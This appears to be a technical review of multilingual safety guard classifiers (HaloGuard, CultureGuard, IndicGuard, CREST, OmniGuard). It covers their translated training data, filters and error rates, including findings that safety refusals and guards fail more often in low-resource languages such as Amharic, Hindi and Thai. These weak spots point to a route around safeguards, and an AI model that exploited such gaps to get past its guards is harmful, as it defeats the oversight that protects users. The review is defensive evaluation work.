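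Tone could have become another clue, because language models tend to turn blunt or slangy messages into polite, standard prose. The developers therefore told the translator to name each message's tone first and then preserve it. They also kept each prompt, its twin and all their translations together in either the training or the test data, so that the test wouldn't include, for example, the Tamil version of a prompt the guard had been trained on in English.

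*HaloGuard 1.0* describes the ratio of harmful to harmless examples as about one to one in each language, but in its own breakdown, harmful examples make up 45.4% of the English data, 36.1% of the African-language data, 28.7% of the data in Indian languages and Nepali, and 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data. One cause of the imbalance is that translators refused harmful text more often than harmless text. Still, a rule that flagged everything in Chinese would now be wrong about three times in four, so the training data no longer reward the original shortcut. The developers publish no scores for the early version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

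### Refusals, repetition and lost intent

The developers used three main filters on the translations. One, the refusal filter, compares the meaning of each output with 16 standard refusals and drops the output if its similarity is above 0.72. Real refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the cut-off is more than 0.1 away from both ranges.

Another filter removes output in which the translator got stuck repeating itself, which happened in more than 27% of one provider's Yoruba output. It checks texts of at least eight words and drops those in which fewer than 40% of the words are distinct or any pair of words occurs four or more times. In a pilot, it caught all the repetitive output the developers had seen and wrongly rejected no Tamil, Czech or Greek text.

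A fluent translation that has lost the harmful request would pass both filters. The intent check was meant to catch these, but it wrongly rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations. The developers concluded that current models can't reliably judge such translations, and switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. They don't say how well it worked in Zulu.

Switching the checker off was probably the right choice. It examined only harmful examples, so leaving it on would have removed nearly all the harmful Amharic and kept the harmless Amharic. A guard trained on that data could have learned to treat Amharic script as a sign of safety, the reverse of the original shortcut.

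But there is now no check on whether harmful prompts remain harmful when translated into those three languages. A prompt softened by translation keeps its "harmful" label. This error is more damaging when the prompt has a harmless twin with the same topic and vocabulary, because a translation that blurs the intent can leave two nearly identical Amharic sentences with opposite labels. The Amharic pilot suggests that such errors are not typical, but 29 accurate translations in a row are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%. The developers report no similar pilot for Hausa or Yoruba.

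### CultureGuard's back-translation check

Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA checked CultureGuard's translated data without a judge that could read the target languages. They started from the English Aegis 2.0 data, adapted culturally specific examples to each target culture, and translated everything into eight languages with Google Translate. They then translated each item back into English and used NVIDIA's English guard, NeMoGuard, to label both the original and the back-translated text. They kept an item only if the two safety labels matched.

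For example, a Bengali translation in MultiJail turned stealing a car into warming one up. The English original is unsafe, but the back-translation would be safe, so the labels would differ and the check would drop the item.

The check doesn't catch changes in meaning that don't change the label. Joshi and colleagues consider a changed label the more serious error for training a guard, and they used a language model's ratings of translation quality to remove the worst of the other errors. They acknowledge that the check discards a good translation if the back-translation is wrong. This could remove a lot of sound data in a language like Amharic, for which machine translation is weaker.

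The check can also miss errors. If NeMoGuard labels both versions, as the description suggests, the check tests only whether the two labels match, not whether they are correct. A harmful prompt that NeMoGuard misses in English will pass even if the translation has removed the harm, because both versions get the label "safe".

Adding the quality filters raised CultureGuard's average F1 over eight tests from 83.12 to 84.17. The whole gain came from four test sets made up entirely or mostly of harmful prompts, where F1 rose by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The other four tests, which use prompts and answers from CultureGuard's and PolyGuard's own benchmarks, also contain many harmless items, and their average stayed at 80.7. The filters may therefore have made the guard more likely to flag text without making it better at telling harmful text from harmless. None of the eight languages is low-resource by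 the usual definitions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filters would work in Bengali or Zulu.

### Native speakers' ratings of translated labels

Native speakers can check the labels more directly. For MrGuard, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini produce three versions of each English prompt: a plain translation, one with local references, and a more idiomatic one meant to be hard to translate back. Native speakers of Arabic, Russian and Chinese, one per language, then rated 100 sentences each. A sentence scored 2 if it kept both the safety label and the meaning of the original, 1 if it kept only the label, and 0 if the label changed.

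| Version | Arabic | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 1.98 | 1.90 | 1.75 |
| With local references | 1.67 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| Hard to translate back | 1.32 | 1.75 | 1.58 |

These averages don't show how many labels changed, but they do set a limit. Each changed label costs two points and each altered meaning costs one, so:

2 − average rating = 2 × share with a changed label + share with only the meaning changed

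The share of changed labels can therefore be at most half the gap between the average score and 2. For plain translations, that limit is 1% in Arabic, 5% in Russian and 12.5% in Chinese. For the hardest Arabic versions, it is 34%. The true shares could be much lower, because altered meanings alone could produce the same averages.

Plain translation seems to have kept most labels in these three languages. Each language had only one rater, so the lower Chinese score may reflect a stricter rater. Nobody rated a low-resource language, where translation errors are likely to be more common.

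Developers have a good reason to use localised prompts despite the risk. *How I Aligned Your Model* points out that translated prompts keep English-centric names and institutions, and in its refusal tests, localised prompts exposed failures that plain translations had missed. But MrGuard's ratings suggest that the further a prompt moves from its English original, the less safely a developer can copy the English label.

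Yang and colleagues also used back-translation, but for almost the opposite purpose. They translated each prompt back into English and measured its similarity to the original. They treated low similarity as a sign of difficulty and saved those prompts for later stages of training. A prompt full of local slang would score low on this measure, but so would a mistranslation. Joshi and colleagues' method would discard the mistranslation if its label had changed, whereas, judged by similarity alone, it would count as a valuable hard example.

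### HaloGuard's results by language

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports error rates by language group and has no group for African languages. Its "Indic" group appears to contain only Hindi, and its "Southeast Asian" group only Thai. Hindi and Thai are the only languages from those groups among the 17 in PolyGuard's benchmark, and the published overall averages match the group scores if each of the 17 counts once. The table therefore labels the groups "Hindi" and "Thai".

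| Language | Harmless flagged, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | Harmless flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

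The developers call their fix for the script shortcut "only partial". They compare these figures with the smaller model's 4.3% false-positive rate in English, but that rate comes from a different set of benchmarks. On the same benchmark, the guard flags Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean about as often as English, and the other European languages less often. If the guard were still more likely to flag non-Latin script in general, its rates for Arabic and Chinese would be higher too. The evidence therefore fits a guard that has largely lost the shortcut but has a separate problem with Hindi and Thai.

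HaloGuard is close to unusable in Hindi and Thai. The smaller model's F1 is 66.2 in Hindi and 66.6 in Thai, compared with 87.1 in English. The published error rates imply that about 43% of the prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 60. On the same benchmark, Joshi and colleagues measured CultureGuard's F1 at 77.7 in Hindi and 77.8 in Thai. CultureGuard is larger, with 8 billion parameters, but size doesn't seem to be HaloGuard's main problem, since HaloGuard's 4B model reached only 67.0 and 68.4.

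The developers attribute the over-flagging to thin coverage, and say that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples in the training data. But their own breakdown lists those shares as 28.7% and 30.1%, both higher than the shares for the European, Arabic-script, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean groups, where the guard does much better. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to make a guard miss harmful text than flag harmless text.

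A single bad translator is also unlikely to be the cause. One model translated the Hindi data and another the Thai, and the same two models translated the Chinese and most of the European data without similar results. Each could still have been poor at one language. A language-specific cut-off might reduce the false alarms, but it is unclear by how much, because the developers set cut-offs by category of harm and publish no AUC by language.

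The developers publish no results for Bengali, or for Zulu and the other African languages. They say they held back up to 70% of the data in the lowest-resource languages to measure how well the guard generalises, but they report no scores on that data. Translated training data may well have improved detection in Zulu. It may also have produced the same over-flagging as in Hindi, which occurred even though Hindi had more web text to begin with and its translations went through the intent check.

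### IndicGuard in Bengali and six unseen languages

In *IndicGuard* (June 2026), Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues describe a guard with 4 billion parameters for English and ten South Asian languages, and they do report results for Bengali. They took most of their material from NVIDIA's CultureGuard dataset and extended it with Google Translate, with about 25,000 training examples per language. The table shows F1 on their combined test set. These scores average the results for safe and unsafe items, so they aren't comparable with the F1 scores for harmful items given above.

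| Guard and task | English | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard, prompts | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.887 |
| IndicGuard, answers | 0.894 | 0.886 | 0.890 |
| CultureGuard, prompts | 0.860 | 0.825 | 0.831 |

IndicGuard loses about a point in Bengali, while CultureGuard, which had no Bengali training data, loses between three and four. This is reasonable evidence that translated examples help in the language they cover. But IndicGuard's training and test items came from the same dataset and were both translated by Google, so it was trained on the test's style of Bengali as well as its definition of harm. IndicGuard missed 30.3% of the unsafe Bengali prompts in a separate set from Kabir and colleagues.

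IndicGuard did worse on culturally specific prompts. Its F1 on them in Bengali was 0.849, compared with 0.923 on prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training. Bramhecha and colleagues translated the culturally adapted examples from NVIDIA's Hindi version, which was adapted for Hindi speakers. Translating those examples into Bengali and Tamil doesn't add harms specific to Bengal or Tamil Nadu.

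The paper's claim that IndicGuard never over-refuses has almost no support. The claim rests on XSTest, an English test of whether a system wrongly rejects harmless prompts that contain alarming words. XSTest normally has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, but the published percentages fit a test that counted 449 of the 450 prompts as unsafe and one as safe. IndicGuard flagged 263 prompts, so if this was the standard set, it must have flagged at least 63 of the safe prompts, or about a quarter.

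Bramhecha and colleagues also tested IndicGuard on six languages missing from its training data. Its F1 on prompts was 0.839 in Nepali, 0.829 in Assamese, 0.806 in Maithili, 0.791 in Sanskrit, 0.769 in Dogri and 0.753 in Konkani. The loss ranges from 4 points in Nepali to almost 13 in Konkani, compared with the average of 0.880 for the languages in the training data, though they describe it as marginal, at about 4 to 8 points. Poor test translations could account for some of the loss.

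These six languages are also an easy test of transfer because all of them are related to languages in the training data, and most share a script with Hindi and Marathi. Assamese is especially close to Bengali and uses nearly the same alphabet. Zulu and Amharic have no such relatives in IndicGuard's training data, so these results give little indication of how well the guard would work in either language.

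## CREST and OmniGuard: detecting harm in languages the guard was not trained on

Developers have translated safety data for HaloGuard, CultureGuard and IndicGuard into a few dozen languages at most. In other languages, a guard has to rely on cross-lingual transfer, as CREST and OmniGuard, both from 2025, are designed to do. CREST's developers trained it on 13 languages and say it supports 100. OmniGuard is a small classifier that takes the internal states of an assistant model as input. Both lost little performance in languages missing from their training data, but most of their test sets contain no harmless prompts, so they can't measure how often the guards flag harmless prompts by mistake.

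### How a boundary learned in English can transfer

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, and revises them at each layer. You can picture a representation as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Models trained on many languages often give a sentence and its translation similar positions, especially in the middle layers. A guard trained on English learns a boundary in this space, with most harmful prompts on one side. It will classify a translated prompt correctly if the prompt falls on the same side as the English original.

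Suppose the space has only two dimensions, and the guard flags any prompt whose first coordinate is above 2. The table gives the average positions of harmful and harmless prompts in English and four invented languages.

| Language | Harmful | Harmless | Result with the English boundary | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | Works | – |
| A | (3.8, 1) | (0.1, 1) | Works | – |
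| B | (1.5, 3) | (−1.5, 3) | Misses most harm | A lower cut-off, near 0 |
| C | (0.4, 5) | (0, 2) | Misses most harm | A new boundary, based on the second coordinate |
| D | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | Misses most harm | A model that understands the language better |

The guard's recall is poor in B, C and D, but for different reasons. In B, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, so AUC stays high and a few labelled examples would be enough to find a better cut-off. In C, the model separates the two groups along a direction that the guard did not learn to use from its English training data. In D, the model represents harmful and harmless prompts the same way, so no classifier that uses these representations can tell them apart.

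### CREST's 13 training languages

The company Repello AI built *CREST* on XLM-R, an open text encoder trained on 100 languages. It translated the MultiJail prompts into each language and averaged XLM-R's representations of them to get one position per language. It then used a standard clustering method to sort the languages into eight groups. Scots Gaelic was grouped with English and German, and Bengali with Hindi. Hausa, Amharic and Xhosa were grouped with Swahili. The published list of 92 languages does not include Zulu.

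The developers chose one to three training languages from each group: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese. They call all 13 high-resource, although Swahili falls in the low tier by web share. They translated the 30,000 English training examples of Aegis 2.0 into the other twelve languages and fine-tuned XLM-R to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The larger version of CREST has 0.56 billion parameters, about a fourteenth as many as Llama Guard 3.

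Over six translated test sets, the larger version of CREST averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English and 84.8 in eleven languages missing from its training data. But four of the six sets contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. Its average over all six would beat CREST's English average if more than about 35% of the prompts in the Aegis 2.0 test set are harmful. The next table therefore separates the all-harmful sets from the two mixed ones, Aegis 2.0 and JBB-Behaviors, where half the JBB-Behaviors requests are harmful.

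| Language | Four all-harmful sets | Aegis 2.0 | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.7 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 90.2 | 82.2 | 74.9 |
| Hausa | 88.4 | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| Icelandic | 85.9 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Thai | 90.0 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| Average of all eleven untrained languages | 88.4 | 81.3 | 73.7 |

CREST caught about as much harm in the untrained languages as in English, but its F1 fell by around 4 points on both test sets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, probably because it flagged more of the harmless ones. In Thai, for example, its F1 on JBB-Behaviors is only 2 points above the 66.7 it would get by flagging every prompt. If recall was about 80% in both languages, as it was on a related all-harmful set, the false-positive rate was roughly 25% in English and 53% in Thai.

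Neither Bengali nor Scots Gaelic is among the eleven, so the claim that CREST supports them rests mostly on how the languages were grouped. The developers' experiments only partly support the grouping. They trained one version on Hindi alone and another on Chinese alone. In six languages from Hindi's group, the Hindi version scored 86.3 and the Chinese version 82.7. In six from Chinese's group, the Chinese version scored only slightly higher, 85.8 to 85.1. Most of the transfer seems to come from XLM-R, and the developers did not compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random.

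Another experiment is more encouraging for developers without local data. The Hindi version scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for a version trained on Assamese, and in Sindhi it did slightly better than a version trained on Sindhi. These averages also come mostly from test sets that contain only harmful items, and the same translation model produced both the training and test items for Indian languages.

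The developers compared CREST with larger guards only in better-resourced languages, except on one set of prompts that mix languages. On the six English test sets, the 2.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard averaged about 89, while CREST and Llama Guard 3 both averaged about 86. CREST beat Llama Guard 3 by 2 to 3 points in French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The developers did not run the other guards on the eleven languages CREST was not trained on, because most don't support those languages. That comparison would still have been useful, since PolyGuard did well in Indonesian without Indonesian training data.

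CREST did much worse on harmful questions about local cultures than on questions translated from standard safety benchmarks. Every question in the local-culture set was harmful, so the larger version's F1 of 56.8 means it missed about 60% of them. The smaller version missed about 47% and the 2.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard about 39%. CREST's developers say this illustrates the limits of machine-translated data. The results also mean that a high score on translated benchmarks is weak evidence that a guard can detect harm that depends on local knowledge.

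### How OmniGuard chooses a layer

CREST's developers took XLM-R's final layer and retrained the whole encoder. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, instead left a large assistant model unchanged and looked for the layer where translations already lie closest together. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 997 sentences in English and their translations into 52 other languages. At each layer, they averaged the representations of all the words in a sentence and calculated a "Universality Score", or U-Score:

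U-Score = average similarity of translation pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The U-Score subtracts the similarity of unrelated sentences from that of translation pairs because some layers represent all text similarly. If translation pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and unrelated sentences 0.90, the layer's U-Score is only 0.05. A layer with similarities of 0.70 and 0.20 scores 0.50 and distinguishes translations from unrelated sentences much better. In Llama 3.3 70B, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81.

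Verma and colleagues then trained a small neural network to classify prompts from their layer-57 representations. The training set was 2,800 examples from the original Aegis data, half of them harmful, translated into 28 other languages and eight simple ciphers of English. Bengali was one of the training languages. Zulu was one of 24 languages kept for testing, and Scots Gaelic was in neither group.

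The classifier's accuracy depended on which layer it used. Across four toxicity test sets, it averaged 73.4% with layer 57, 68.3% with layer 75, 64.4% with layer 10 and 59.1% with the last layer. These sets contain many harmless items, so flagging more text would not explain the gain. But the team tested only three other layers, none close to layer 57, so the result shows that the U-Score finds a good region of the model, not necessarily the best layer.

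### OmniGuard's accuracy and speed

OmniGuard's average accuracy on seven translated test sets was 84.9%, compared with 66.1% for PolyGuard. These averages include 20 ciphers, on which PolyGuard scored only 21%. An operator worried about Zulu or Bengali should look at the results for natural languages:

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% |
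| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 88.1% | 76.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% |
| DuoGuard | 71.4% | 46.3% |

OmniGuard's score fell by less than 3 points from high-resource to low-resource languages, while PolyGuard's fell by 15. OmniGuard scored 6 points higher than PolyGuard in low-resource languages and 6 points lower in high-resource ones. The low-resource average includes languages both seen and not seen in training, and it does not separate out Zulu.

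Accuracy on these tests mostly measures recall, the share of harmful text that a guard catches. A baseline that flagged almost nothing scored about 0% on five of the seven translated sets and 50% on the other two, so the five must be almost entirely harmful and the other two about half harmless. OmniGuard's lead over PolyGuard comes from the five harmful sets. PolyGuard was ahead by 1.5 to 1.7 points on the two mixed sets, even with the ciphers included, and slightly ahead on collections of toxic Thai and Ukrainian text.

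The pattern was the same in unseen languages. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned PolyGuard on OmniGuard's training languages and tested both models on the remaining languages, a third of which were ciphers. OmniGuard caught 84% to 87% of the prompts on the all-harmful sets, compared with 72% to 80% for PolyGuard. On the mixed sets, PolyGuard was about a point more accurate. OmniGuard may just flag text more readily, and AUC scores would show whether it is also better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

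OmniGuard's speed advantage is more certain. It classified 520 prompts in 0.04 seconds, while DuoGuard, the next fastest, took 4.85 seconds, Llama Guard 3 took 87 and PolyGuard took 410. The 0.04 seconds covers only the small classifier and leaves out the assistant's processing of the prompt, which has to happen anyway. An operator who uses a different assistant would have to either run a 70-billion-parameter model just for the guard or choose a layer of their own assistant and train a classifier for it.

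The method also requires access to the assistant's internal representations. An operator who uses a closed model through a paid service doesn't have that access, although the model's developer does.

The classifier takes the assistant's own representations as input, so it is likely to fail in languages the assistant handles poorly. Verma and colleagues found that OmniGuard was generally more accurate in languages where Llama 3.3 was better at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. A failure in a language the assistant handles poorly may do limited harm if the assistant can't give a usable answer either. The danger is greater in languages where the assistant can give useful answers but its safety training has little effect.

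### A weak refusal signal in four African languages

CREST and OmniGuard both assume that models represent harmful prompts similarly across languages. Earlier work on refusals supported this. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 languages and found that a single direction in a model's internal space, calculated from English prompts, also controls refusals in the other languages.

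Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, dispute that this holds for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They machine-translated harmful questions into the four languages, and native speakers corrected the translations and wrote localised versions. At layer 16 of three open models, the team subtracted the average representation of harmless English prompts from that of harmful ones. They did the same in each African language and measured how much of the English difference remained:

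retained share = (English difference · other difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference)

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. In the two-dimensional example, the English difference is (4, 0). Language B's is (3, 0), which gives 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. Language C's is (0.4, 3), which gives 1.6 ÷ 16, or 10%. The real results for the corrected translations were mostly lower still:

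| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |

Six of the twelve shares are negative, meaning harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones along the English direction. Only Swahili in Llama has a share of 10% or more. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, so the measure seems to reflect how the models behave.

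A model can represent harm in a language even when the retained share is low. Language C retains only 10%, but its harmful and harmless prompts are 3 units apart, almost as far as in English. A classifier trained on a few examples from C could separate them. In Mistral, one of the real models, a classifier trained on English sometimes gave harmful Swahili prompts a high probability of being unsafe, even though the retained share was negative.

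The choice of harmless prompts may also have lowered the shares. Oppong and colleagues took the English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi prompts from a collection of translated sentences, and the rest from general instruction data. The difference between harmful and harmless text in each language therefore also reflects how the datasets differ in topic and style. Two languages could have low retained shares even if the model treated harm identically in both.

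The same problem weakens the paper's explanation that models encode harmful concepts without routing them to their safety mechanisms. Oppong and colleagues point out that the differences for literal and localised prompts are almost parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both. If that average is far from the harmful prompts because it comes from a different kind of text, the two differences will be nearly parallel whatever the harmful prompts mean. The team describes its evidence as correlational and limits its conclusions to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

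### Detecting harm that the model does not refuse

A more direct test supports the same explanation and suggests that harm is often detectable even when the refusal signal is weak. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. The team then calculated a "harmfulness direction" from ten high-resource languages and scored every prompt along it. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in all of them.

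Harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, as in language B. A cut-off chosen on high-resource data therefore often worked badly, especially for Qwen and Llama, but one or two harmful and harmless examples from the target language often improved it. In the clearest case, Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful Amharic prompts, while a small classifier using its representations labelled 83.6% of them harmful. The classifier combined ten directions from the high-resource languages and was fitted on 32 harmful and 32 harmless Amharic examples.

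These results conflict with the negative shares that Oppong and colleagues found for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen. If harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average, AUC would normally be below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues averaged ten languages instead of using English alone and read a slightly different layer, but neither change seems likely to reverse the sign. A difference in the harmless prompts is a more plausible cause. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless English prompts in every language, so their comparison between languages is more reliable.

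Their AUC scores may still overstate how well the models recognise harm. The harmless prompts are everyday instructions, while the harmful ones mostly come from collections of blatantly dangerous requests, so a score could separate the two by subject alone. HaloGuard's developers wrote matching harmless prompts on the same subjects to prevent this, but the test by Aziz and colleagues has none. When Aziz and colleagues switched to harmful prompts from other benchmarks, they kept the everyday instructions for comparison. The best classifier for Gemma then had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless prompts passed) of 93% on MultiJail, while the best for Llama reached only 77%.

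Aziz and colleagues also strengthened the harmfulness direction inside the model whenever their classifier labelled a prompt harmful. Refusals of harmful prompts in the six languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled two thirds of the harmful prompts that the model still answered. An operator who used the same classifier as an input guard could have blocked those two thirds, because a guard can block a prompt without relying on the model to refuse it.

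*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* reports a similar pattern in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, where the refusal mechanism exists inside the model but fails to activate. So a weak refusal signal does not mean that harm is undetectable. A separate guard may still miss the harm, because the guard has its own representations. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, for example, barely separated hateful from harmless text in Arabic.

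Aziz and colleagues also retrained OmniGuard's type of classifier on the three smaller models, using only high-resource languages and then a few target-language examples. Their own much simpler classifier did about as well or better. When a model's representations already separate harmful from harmless text, a developer may gain more from a few examples in the target language than from a more complex classifier.

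### Training translations to lie closer together

A developer can also change the representations during training. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a detector of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round an assistant's safety training. It uses contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of jailbreak prompts together across languages and pushes those of harmless prompts away. In the two-dimensional example, this would move the representations of harmful prompts in languages B and C towards those in English.

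The training data began as 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks. The team translated them into ten languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili, and used a back-translation check to remove poor translations. To test transfer, they left one language out of training at a time and tested the detector on it:

| Language left out | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 100% | 93.3% | 0.966 |
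| Swahili | 100% | 96.7% | 0.983 |
| Burmese | 92.6% | 83.3% | 0.877 |
| Average of all ten | – | – | 0.971 |

Each language had only 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts. The Bengali recall means 28 of 30 jailbreaks were caught, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 98%. Bengali also had six other South Asian languages in the training data, while Burmese, which did worst, had no close relative there. F1 stayed above 0.95 even when the team left out six languages at once.

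When trained only on the English prompts, the detector failed to transfer, catching 10.6% of jailbreaks across the eleven test languages. The same encoder without contrastive learning caught 47.3%. Contrastive learning has no translations to pull together when all the examples are in English, and it may have tied the detector more closely to English.

The translated data seem to account for most of the final result. An ordinary encoder fine-tuned on the same data reached an F1 of 0.968, while the full method averaged 0.973 over five runs, with a best of 0.985. Jiang and colleagues report a larger benefit from the contrastive part in another comparison, where removing it alone lowered F1 to 0.943, so the size of its contribution is uncertain. Adding translated examples made a large difference to both versions of the detector.
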